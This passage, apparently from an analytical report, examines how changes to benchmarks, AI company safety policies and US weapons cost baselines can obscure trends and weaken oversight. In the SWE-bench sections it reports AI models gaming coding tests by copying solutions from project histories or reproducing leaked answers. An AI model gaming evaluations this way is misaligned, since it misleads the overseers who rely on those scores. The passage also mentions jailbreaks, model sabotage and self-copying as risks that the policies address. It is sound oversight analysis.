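| OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified | Faulty tests and leaked answers | None in the audit | Doubtful near the top of the scale |
| OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro | About 30% of tasks broken | None in the audit | Unknown |

In January 2026, METR (2026) added 73 tasks to its test suite, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31.

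The new tasks made old models look weaker and recent ones stronger. The first GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. As a result, GPT-5's horizon went from 26 times as long as GPT-4's to 61 times as long. The seven models that METR lists under both versions stayed in the same order.

METR's estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which means growth by a factor of 6.9 a year instead of 4.6. Part of the difference may come from the smaller set of models, because METR re-estimated only 14. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, at 196 days under both versions, but the three oldest models in the new trend kept their old estimates. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty, and that the better test is worth a small break in continuity. Both growth rates are fast, but anyone who claims that progress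 sped up in January 2026 first has to rule out the change of tasks as the cause.

METR also moved to different software for running the tests, called Inspect, and checked the two changes separately. Its results for OpenAI's model o3 show how to do this:

| o3's 50% horizon | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Old software (Vivaria) | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |
| New software (Inspect) | 78 minutes | 119 minutes |

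The new tasks added 22 minutes with the old software and 41 with the new. The software change took away 16 minutes on the old tasks and added 3 on the new ones. All four estimates have wide, overlapping confidence intervals, so these differences are partly noise. Readers can still use the table to tell whether the new software was responsible for the rise, which they can't tell from the total change of 25 minutes.

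Five weeks after releasing version 1.1, METR corrected a mistake in its formula. An extra term had made the fitted curves too shallow, which lowered the 50% horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones. This made growth look slightly too fast. METR had kept the results, so it could recompute every horizon without running any model again. With a doubling time of 131 days, a 20% cut in a horizon is equivalent to only about six weeks of progress.

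The research organisation Epoch AI runs **FrontierMath**, a set of very hard maths problems with short, checkable answers. Epoch AI once knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and, to be cautious, assumed that 10% had errors. In May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems as corrected and 12 as removed, out of 350.

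An error in an answer key usually lowers scores, because it marks correct answers wrong, so fixing it usually raises them. Removing problems can also raise a score. If a model had solved 20 of the 50 hardest problems and none of the seven that Epoch removed from that group, its score would rise from 40% to 47% without the model solving any more problems. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar.

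Epoch AI kept the old version of FrontierMath online, with a dated list of changes. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro 19% on the hardest group of problems, and OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra on version 2. Comparing those scores directly would mix the effect of a better model with the effect of a corrected test. The old page also records that in November 2025 Epoch gave models ten times as much text to work with, because more of them were running out, so scores from before and after that change aren't directly comparable either.

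The best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 often failed. Engineers found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests, for example, required a function name that was not in the task description. If no model could fairly pass those 82 tasks, the highest fair score would be about 84%, so the slowdown may have come from the test.

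OpenAI also found that every leading model it checked could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions, which means that this material was in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. So the faulty tests lowered scores while leaked answers raised them, and nobody can tell from the total how far the two effects cancel out.

OpenAI abandoned a benchmark on which Anthropic's models had led for most of its history, which could raise doubts about its motives, but it published examples that others can check, including some from its own model. A stronger criticism is that the audit began with tasks that a model often failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict and miss those that were too lenient. METR's maintainers had found many bad repairs that passed. Removing only the overly strict tests would raise every score and leave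 the lenient ones in place.

**SWE-bench Pro.** OpenAI recommended this newer benchmark as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation within months. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. This time the reviewers also looked for tests that were too lenient, and the engineers assigned that fault to 9.4% of the tasks.

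If 30% of the tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored more than 70%. The model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed some of the broken tasks, perhaps because their tests were lenient or because it had found the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives some support for the second explanation. It reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

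Missing tasks have mattered much less than missing Afghan police ratings did. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that Epoch uses 484 of the 500 tasks because 16 do not run reliably on its computers. This could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and it changed the score of one model Epoch checked by 0.1. Epoch's upgrade of its harness in February 2026 had a much larger effect, raising scores significantly. Epoch therefore re-tested the most important models and now hides the older results from its main chart.

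### A procedure for comparing scores across a change

1. *Fix the version.* Before the test, write down the task list, grader, harness, reasoning effort, limits on time and text, and number of attempts. Launch charts for OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra give version numbers for several benchmarks, as the list in thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, shows. A version number for the tasks does not identify the harness, though, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores show how much that can matter.
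2. *Re-run an old model under the new rule.* One weak model and one strong one are better than two similar ones, because a revision can move them in opposite directions, as METR's did.
3. *Report both versions.* With two models and two rules, this means four scores. If the developer changed the harness and the tasks together, it should also test each change separately, as METR did with o3.
4. *Have an outsider repeat the test.* The outsider should choose some of the settings and have the right to publish whatever it finds.

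The second step fails when a company has withdrawn the old model, which was one of METR's reasons for re-estimating only 14 of 33 models. If only the grading has changed, evaluators can re-grade saved answers instead. In January 2026 Epoch found faults in two FrontierMath problems. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch could re-grade the old answers. The other had an error in the question, so Epoch had to run the models again, and it did so only for those that had scored over 10%. A change of harness also requires new runs, so evaluators should make them while the old model is still available.

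Money and time limit how many combinations anyone can test. ARC Prize's runs of Astra cost between $17,000 and $50,000 each, and the twelve combinations of harness and effort cost about $359,000 in total. A horizon estimate takes METR about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks. An evaluator who can't repeat everything could re-run a random sample of tasks under both rules, which will usually reveal a 20-point change but not a 2-point change.

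Outside testers are often not fully independent of AI developers. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post about the results. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on private information. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. By contrast, xAI paid Epoch to test its model Grok 4, but Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and kept full control over what it published. An overseer should ask separately about access, payment and the right to publish.

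Re-running an old model doesn't reveal leaked answers either. If a new model learned the solutions in training and the old one did not, the gap between them looks like progress under both rules. Blocking access to the answers during the test can expose models that look them up, but not those that learned them in training. Hyrax (2026) reports that when Cursor, a maker of coding tools, blocked access to the internet and the projects' histories, the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. This account of Cursor's research is second-hand, and Cursor sells a competing model, although that model's score fell too.

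An evaluator can check whether a model learned answers in training by comparing its results on published and private tasks. When METR used only its private tasks, most models' time horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that fall came from removing a handful of published machine-learning tasks. METR concluded that it probably showed how much a few tasks can move a horizon, rather than that the model had learned the answers. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them, and the model also does unusually well on similar tasks elsewhere.

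## Changed thresholds and milestones at AI companies

Several leading AI developers have published policies that tie their safeguards to capability thresholds. The company usually writes the threshold, tests its own model and decides whether the model has crossed it, and can then rewrite the policy. By contrast, GAO and SIGAR audited force counts that other people had produced.

### How a threshold leads to a safeguard

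Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times. The procedure in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, had five steps:

1. Anthropic checked whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed. This meant a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better methods, or six months of improvements in how to get results from a model.
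2. If it was, staff tested the model against each capability threshold, using versions without the safety training that might hide its abilities.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decided whether the model was clearly below the threshold. If they could not show that it was, Anthropic had to treat the model as having crossed it.
4. Anthropic then had to meet the matching safeguards. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) had a deployment standard, against misuse by users, and a security standard, against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).
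5. Anthropic also had to confirm that the model did not need the next level of safeguards, ASL-4.

One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that crossed it needed both ASL-3 standards. If Anthropic could not meet them immediately, it could use temporary measures that gave the same protection. Failing that, it had to withdraw the model or delete its weights, and it could not train anything as capable until the security standard was in place.

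A company can therefore loosen such a policy by raising the threshold, which postpones the duty, or by weakening the required safeguard, which makes the duty easier to meet. Either change can turn a breach into compliance even if the model and the company's security stay the same.

Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to account. Anthropic also keeps old versions online with a log of changes, so outsiders can compare the wording.

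### Missed requirements and looser rules in 2024

When Anthropic issued version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it listed four ways it had fallen short of the first version. The table shows them alongside the new rules.

| Shortfall under version 1.0 | Rule in version 2.0 |
|---|---|
| A round of tests finished three days after the three-month limit | The limit became six months |
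| Staff replaced the specified autonomy tests without updating the policy | The policy no longer specified tests in advance |
| Tests in one area were not designed to show a required sixfold safety margin | Informal forecasts replaced the margin |
| Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best from a model | A general duty to match an attacker's likely effort replaced some specific rules, and Anthropic began to track the gaps |

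In all four cases the new rule was looser or less specific than the one Anthropic had missed. This pattern looks bad on the test of whether every change helped the organisation that made it, but the reasons for the changes are mostly good. The three-month limit had made teams rush, nobody could measure the sixfold margin with confidence, and a three-day delay is trivial. Version 2.0 also added requirements, including a new threshold for AI research and written reports on each decision. Outsiders know about the shortfalls only because Anthropic disclosed them voluntarily.

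An overseer who later finds that Anthropic complied with its policy should remember that the company had changed some of the rules to bring them closer to what it was doing.

### Insiders and the ASL-3 security standard

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic changed a footnote about employees who might steal the model's weights. Version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since March, committed the company to mitigating "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 covered "basic insider risk" and excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

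The new footnote defined sophistication by access instead of skill. An insider counted as sophisticated if they had standing access to "systems that process model weights" or could request temporary access.

| Who tries to steal the weights | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee with no access to those systems | Covered | Covered |
| Employee who can request access, acting alone | Probably covered | Excluded |
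| Employee with standing access, acting alone | Probably covered | Excluded |
| Unskilled employee working for a foreign state | Unclear | Excluded |
| Highly skilled employee working for a foreign state | Excluded | Excluded |

The fourth row is unclear because the main text of both versions excluded state programmes that targeted Anthropic by compromising its staff. The important change is therefore in the second and third rows, which concern employees acting for themselves or for a criminal group.

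Anthropic called this "a minor revision". The size of the change depends on how many people the new wording excludes because they have access or can request it, and the policy does not give that number. In its changelog, Anthropic refers to a "relatively small number" of employees who might be capable of theft, but Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suspected that the exclusion could cover a large share of the technical staff.

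Anthropic argued that neither danger the standard addressed depended much on insiders. The weapons scenarios that worried it involved many people gaining access to an unguarded model, which it thought was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a prompting method that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft. In AI research, it mainly worried that a model might sabotage the company from within.

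Greenblatt replied that a thief might steal a valuable model for other reasons, and that the model could then spread widely. A less careful rival could also use the stolen model to speed up its own AI research. ASL-3 security had to be good enough for every model up to the ASL-4 thresholds, including models far more capable than Opus 4. He had some sympathy for Anthropic's argument about weapons, but much less for its argument about research.

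He also pointed out that criminal hackers, whom the standard still covered, often take over an employee's account. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a control that partly addresses this. Anyone who needs access to the weights must use a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires. So Anthropic did restrict employees whom the standard no longer covered, and its security may not have fallen when the wording changed.

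The timing is harder to defend. After launching its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had decided to apply ASL-3 to its next and most advanced model. By 14 May it knew the standard would soon matter and could see how its security compared with it. None of its stated reasons was new that week, and all would have applied equally to version 2.1, published six weeks earlier. But honest changes also cluster around deadlines.

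Greenblatt worried that Anthropic might have been in breach of the old wording before it changed. Anthropic called its use of ASL-3 precautionary because it had not determined that Opus 4 needed it. But it had been unable to rule out the need, and under its own policy that was enough to make the safeguards compulsory. Greenblatt listed several innocent explanations:

- Anthropic may have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep, or kept the weights only in secure storage until the wording changed.
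- A late security review may have found a gap, which Anthropic covered temporarily.
- Anthropic may have reached its decision about Opus 4 only after 14 May. He hoped this was not the explanation, because it would have left at most eight days before release.

Public documents don't show which of these is true, if any. Three internal records probably would: the date of the decision on Opus 4, the security reviews from that spring, and the number of employees who could get access. Anthropic had promised to commission an outside review of its procedures about once a year, and a reviewer could ask for all three.

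The standard also included an expectation that 5–10% of employees would work on security or "security-adjacent" tasks. Anthropic reported 5.2%. In a company of 1,000, that would be 52 people, and reclassifying three of them would bring the figure below 5%. Whether Anthropic met the expectation could therefore depend on how it interpreted the vague term "security-adjacent", although a single result just above a threshold does not prove that the definition hid a shortfall.

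### The promise to define ASL-4

On the day of the Opus 4 release, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of abandoning its 2023 commitment "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Anthropic had released Opus 4 under ASL-3, and Obsolete could find no public definition of ASL-4.

An Anthropic spokesperson first told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated. After publication, the company added that its current policy did specify capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had covered both the thresholds and "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was approaching those thresholds.

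| What "define ASL-4" could mean | In version 2.2? |
|---|---|
| The abilities that would call for ASL-4 | Yes, one threshold for weapons and one for AI research |
| Warning-sign tests for those abilities | No |
| The ASL-4 safeguards | Only in outline, with details promised in "a future update" |

Anthropic is therefore right about the first row, and Obsolete is right about the second. The answer for the third row depends partly on what "ASL" means. In 2023 the term referred to both models and safeguards, but since October 2024 it has referred only to safeguards. Under the newer meaning, a definition of ASL-4 would be a list of protections, and version 2.2 contained little more than a promise that the security standard would guard against theft by states.

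Anthropic was still able to judge that Opus 4 was below the ASL-4 thresholds without the missing safeguards. They would matter when a later model crossed a threshold and the company needed to know what to build.

Anthropic had formally dropped the promise in version 2.1, 52 days before the release. By then it had seen Claude 3.7 Sonnet improve on weapons-related tests, so it could expect the promise to fall due soon. It explained that a model may be close to one threshold for dangerous abilities and far from another. This is a sensible objection to grouping thresholds by level, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic could not publish warning tests for each threshold separately. Anthropic gave a better reason in October 2024, when it said its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance.

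Anthropic stated in the policy's changelog that it had dropped the commitment and explained why. The summary on its website mentioned only the replacement, a promise to reconsider all the thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anyone who relied on the summary would not have learned that the old commitment was gone.

### The threshold for automated AI research

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic reduced it to a checkpoint that would prompt more testing but not automatically trigger ASL-3 safeguards, because it no longer believed that the abilities first described required them. In the same revision, Anthropic added a threshold for AI research, which it has reworded repeatedly since.

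| Version | When a model crosses the research threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | It can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically accelerate AI progress |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The two halves become separate thresholds, with stronger safeguards for the second |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The remaining test refers to fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
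| 3.1, April 2026 | The doubling must be in AI capabilities overall, not in researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress has doubled and seems likely to accelerate further |

The first row is based on ETO's archived copy of the combined wording, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, and the last on version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

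On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level researcher threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its policy, a complete rewrite, and the current policy contains no entry-level threshold.

Anthropic may have given up little protection by removing this threshold, though removing one just as models approach it deserves suspicion. Crossing it required ASL-3 security, which the company already had for its strongest models, and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic had already promised sabotage reports for every future model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. The current policy also has a separate threshold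 for AI systems that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage, which a model might reach earlier than the one that was removed.

The change mainly removed a public yes-or-no answer to a question most people can understand. An overseer can still ask Anthropic whether its latest model would have crossed the old threshold, and what evidence supports the answer.

*Dramatic acceleration.* Under version 2.2, the baseline was the average rate of progress from 2018 to 2024, which Anthropic estimated as a 35-fold increase in effective compute per year. Two years of progress in one would mean a 1,225-fold increase (35 × 35), which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. Under version 3.4, progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. If that fastest rate were 50-fold per year, a model would have to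 bring about a 2,500-fold increase (50 × 50). The updated baseline may be more accurate, but in this example it also more than doubles the required increase.

The April revision also ruled out the reading that doubling researchers' productivity would be enough to cross the threshold. If every researcher becomes twice as productive but the supply of computer chips stays the same, progress will probably less than double, and under version 3.1 this does not cross the threshold. Anthropic said on its website that the clarification did not significantly change the policy's substance, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the policy's changelog.

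The July revision settled how to treat cases where AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. In one hypothetical example, a chip shortage reduces the pace people could achieve without AI.

| Units of progress per year | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Without help from AI | 10 | 4 |
| With help from AI | 10 | 10 |

AI has made progress two and a half times as fast as it would otherwise be, yet the overall pace has not changed. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace may stay steady. This is a reasonable way to forecast progress but a less convincing guide to security, because a thief with plenty of chips could steal the same model and go two and a half times as fast.

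The threshold's wording also affects when Anthropic must get an outside review. A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable", and any heavily redacted risk report that covers it must then be reviewed externally. A harder threshold delays that requirement, although since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review at any time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists the changed research threshold near the beginning, where readers are likely to see it.

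### The commitment to pause

Version 3.0 removed the general promise to stop if safeguards were not ready. The table compares the texts of versions 2.2 and 3.4 for a model that needs stronger safeguards than Anthropic has in place. The last column applies only to "highly capable" models.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Use equivalent temporary measures, or withdraw the model and pause training | Delay for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
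| Every competitor at that level has strong safeguards | The same | Delay until it matches them |
| A competitor at that level lacks strong safeguards | The same, with an option to lower the requirement | No commitment to delay |

Anthropic said it gave up the commitment because of a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument doesn't depend on any test result, so it meets the criterion that a reason for a change should still hold if the results had been good. But Anthropic wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment in preparation for a problem it expected to face.

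The rewrite turned an exception in the old promise into the normal rule. A footnote in version 2.2 had let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

Anthropic also changed how its policy handles uncertainty. Under version 2.2, doubt about a model's abilities triggered safeguards. Under version 3.4, the commitments to delay apply only when Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so it is free to continue when it lacks that evidence. The company expects that it often won't have enough information.

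GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes that Anthropic must keep at least ASL-3 protections for models that cross its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, regardless of what others do. The thresholds no longer mention nuclear or radiological weapons, which version 2.2 of the policy included.

Anthropic can still choose to pause, as it made explicit in version 3.1. On 30 November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). But because Anthropic removed its promise to pause, an overseer has no written condition against which to judge when the company stops or resumes.

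In return, the rewrite introduced risk reports every three to six months and a roadmap of dated goals. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken goals simply because it cannot meet them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of completed goals, which is good practice because readers can check against it directly.

One of Anthropic's goals was to find ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its "bug bounty", which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. The company declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after a comparison that used its biological weapons safeguards. An overseer should ask whether it also tested the chemical weapons safeguards.

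### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, first appeared in December 2023, and the company revised it in April 2025.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, critical |
| Dangers tracked | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, model autonomy | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, AI self-improvement |
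| Condition for release | A rating of medium or lower once safeguards are in place | For a high-capability model, safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm |
| If a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Not addressed | OpenAI may adjust its own requirements |

A "high" model can now be released, as the third row shows, but this does not necessarily lower the standard. The old rating took safeguards into account, so a dangerous model with strong enough protections could have qualified as "medium". The new framework separates the model's ability from the protections around it, which makes each easier to examine. Whether the standard fell depends on how much protection OpenAI accepts as sufficient, which is not clear from the wording.

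OpenAI removed persuasion from the list entirely, saying it would address it through usage rules and investigations of misuse instead. Its published persuasion ratings for models such as GPT-4o and o1 had been no higher than "medium", so the removal did not lift a restriction that was already stopping a release. But much greater powers of persuasion in a later model would no longer trigger any requirements under the framework.

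OpenAI's clause about rivals resembles the footnote in Anthropic's version 2.2. Before using the clause, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions help an overseer because each should leave a dated record, although OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

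### The "automated research intern"

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced an internal goal of having an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028. He warned that the company might completely fail to meet these goals. The announcement included no test that outsiders could use to judge whether they had been met.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in a post called *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the goal. It described the intern as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities.

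OpenAI had no earlier definition of "intern" to change, so this is not strictly a redefinition. It still leaves an overseer in a similar position, because OpenAI could choose what the word meant when it already knew what its systems could do. The description itself is reasonable, since human interns also work under direction on tasks that others have defined, and few people would have expected an intern to set a laboratory's priorities.

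Help Net Security reported that over half of the agents' successful tasks in the 4–8 hour range needed human intervention. If, for illustration, agents completed 70 out of 100 such tasks, they completed fewer than 35 without help. Those tasks are much shorter than the few days in OpenAI's description. The figure does not show how much work people did, because stepping in for two minutes and rewriting half the code would both count as interventions.

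OpenAI could avoid the same argument in 2028 by publishing its test for a "true automated researcher" now. The test would need to specify the tasks, the permitted amount of help and the required success rate.

### Research that Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Work counts towards this figure when it reaches a level Anthropic calls AL4. People still supervise at that level, so readers could take "leads" to mean more independence than AL4 involves.

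Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings, and no independent re-rating appears to have been published. The models may be too generous to Claude, but the February figure limits how much of the result a constant bias could explain. If the same rater had wrongly credited Claude with 10% of the work that people led, the February figure would have been at least about 10%. It was under 1%, so the same error rate in August would have added less than one point to the 26%.

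This reassurance fails if the rater changed between the two months, because a newer model may apply the same definition differently. It also fails if the rater makes most of its mistakes on borderline work, where Claude did nearly everything but a person made the main decisions. There may have been little such work in February and a great deal by August, in which case even the same rater would have made many more mistakes in August.

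Outside researchers could test both possibilities by blindly re-grading 400 random pieces of work from each month. If they found that the August share was about 26%, the sampling error would be roughly four percentage points either way, which is small enough to confirm most of the rise.

They would also need to know what unit Anthropic uses to measure the work. If Claude leads 26 of 100 tasks, and those take an hour each while the other 74 take ten hours each, it leads 26% of the work by task count but only about 3% by hours.

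## Setting rules for changing a measure before they are needed

In most of the earlier cases, overseers had to work out afterwards what a programme had changed, often without the records they needed. A rule agreed at the start can spare them this work by requiring a programme to keep the old record whenever it changes a measure. The United States has applied a strict version of this rule to the cost of its weapons since 2006.

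### Baselines that reset to zero

Each major American weapons programme has a baseline document that sets out its planned cost, quantity, schedule and performance. The 1982 Nunn-McCurdy law requires the Department of Defense to report to Congress when the cost per unit rises too far. For many years, a rise of 15% above the latest baseline required a report, and a rise of 25% required formal certification that the programme should continue.

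The Department could also approve a new baseline, which reset the measured growth to zero. It often had good reason to, since managers can't plan around a cost or date that nobody can meet. But the reports to Congress measured inflation-adjusted growth only from the latest baseline. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) found that the Department had reset the baseline more than once for 49 of the 81 programmes it reported on in 2003. It had reset the F/A-22 fighter's baseline 14 times.

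| Growth in unit cost, after inflation | Since the latest baseline (reported) | Since the original baseline (not reported) |
|---|---|---|
| F/A-22 fighter | −0.3% in 4 months | +72% in 143 months |
| H-1 helicopter upgrades | −1% in 20 months | +102% in 87 months |
| V-22 aircraft | +6% in 20 months | +132% in 212 months |
| Javelin anti-tank missile | +4% in 34 months | +208% in 174 months |

The reports did give growth over a programme's whole life, but without adjusting for inflation, which could mislead just as badly. The estimate for the F/A-18E/F fighter went from $94.6 million to $94.9 million per aircraft, which looks like almost no growth. In 2005 dollars, it rose from $70.2 million to $96.0 million, or 37%.

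### The 2006 rule

In January 2006 Congress kept the comparison with the current baseline and added a comparison with the original baseline. A programme is now in breach if it reaches the limit for either comparison.

| Type of breach | Above the current baseline | Above the original baseline | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% | The Department notifies Congress |
| Critical | 25% | 50% | The Secretary of Defense must end the programme or certify that it should continue |

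According to a Department of Defense page on the rules, Congress wanted to stop programmes from resetting their baselines just before cost growth reached 15%. In a hypothetical programme, aircraft are expected to cost $100 million each, and whenever the estimate rises by about 14%, officials make the new estimate the baseline.

| New estimate | Current baseline | Above current | Above original | Before 2006 | Since 2006 |
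|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $114m | $100m | 14% | 14% | No breach | No breach |
| $130m | $114m | 14% | 30% | No breach | Significant |
| $148m | $130m | 14% | 48% | No breach | Significant |
| $169m | $148m | 14% | 69% | No breach | Critical |

Under the old rule this programme could have become 69% more expensive without a single report of a breach.

GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) counted 17 breaches in the reports for 2005, the first to use the new comparison, up from seven the year before. Thirteen of the 17 were breaches of the original baseline, and only two programmes had exceeded both limits. At most six would therefore have counted under the old rule, so cost control had probably not got worse. The rule change created a break in the series, so breach counts from before and after it are not directly comparable.

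Congress made an exception for programmes that were already more than 50% over their original baseline when the law took effect. The rule treated their current baseline as the original one. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Resetting the Baseline*, the F-22A (the F/A-22 under a later name) and the Global Hawk drone both avoided a breach this way. The exception therefore covered one of the programmes that had best shown why the rule was needed. The law still required reports on such programmes to show the first baseline, which preserved the record, though nobody had to act on it.

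The original baseline can also change later. The text in PolicyRisk's *Baseline Description* allows a revised baseline to replace the original only after a critical breach, and requires the Department to give Congress its reasons. This is a strict condition, but it means that only the programmes with the worst overruns can have their growth measured from zero again. Defense Daily's *GAO: Nuclear Modernization Programs Show Mixed Progress* reported in 2026 that the Sentinel nuclear missile programme was still being restructured after a critical breach. Its next baseline could become its "original" one, so anyone who wants to know the full growth will need to keep a copy of the first.

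The percentages seem to have stayed the same since 2006. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) gives all four, and an unofficial copy of the statute from March 2026, FedLexGraph's *Cost Growth—Unit Cost Reports (Nunn-McCurdy)*, still has the 15% and 30% limits. The main amendment since then came in 2009, when Congress made termination the default after a critical breach. The Department also has to analyse the causes of the overrun before it can continue the programme.

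It is unclear whether the rule has restrained costs. The Congressional Research Service reports an average of 2.4 breaches a year in the decade from 2012, down from about 5.7 a year between 1997 and 2009. But the 2009 reform may have contributed to the fall, and the rule covers only programmes on the Department's main list. Some newer programmes use a faster route called "middle tier" acquisition and may not be covered. Few programmes have ended because of a breach. Of the 18 that breached more than once between 1997 and 2009, the Department refused to recertify only one.

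### How programmes get around a cost baseline

Unit cost depends on how many units the government buys. In 2002 the Army's Comanche helicopter programme cut its order from 1,213 aircraft to 650, and the unit cost rose by 62%, from $31.3 million to $50.6 million. Under the Department's policy, growth caused by a smaller order did not count towards a breach. The Department therefore reported growth of 18%, which was below the 25% that would have required certification. GAO calculated that without adjustments for smaller orders or added capabilities, 19 programmes instead of 10 would have exceeded the 25% limit between 2001 and 2003. Most of the adjustments did not appear in the reports to Congress.

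The Department's policy had some justification. The Army cut its order for Excalibur, a guided artillery shell, from 30,000 to 6,264 because it had decided it needed fewer. The unit cost nearly tripled while the total cost fell by 36%, so the breach was weak evidence of how well the programme had been managed. But the Department also blamed a breach by the DDG-1000 destroyer programme on a cut from ten ships to three, even though it had found in its own analysis that four of the ship's new technologies were immature at the start.

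GAO suggested tracking research and development costs too, since these don't depend on how many units the government buys. If the same percentages had applied to those costs alone in 2009, 13 more programmes would have been in breach. An overseer who fixes the definition of a ratio should also ask for its numerator and denominator, because a programme can change either.

Delays and secrecy also made the old reports less useful. Congress learned of new baselines about six months late on average in 2003 and 2004. The Department also classified about half of its reports in full, although usually only one of the 18 sections contained secret data. That section covered performance, such as speed and range, so GAO's study of the resets did not cover performance.

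### The F-35A's combat radius

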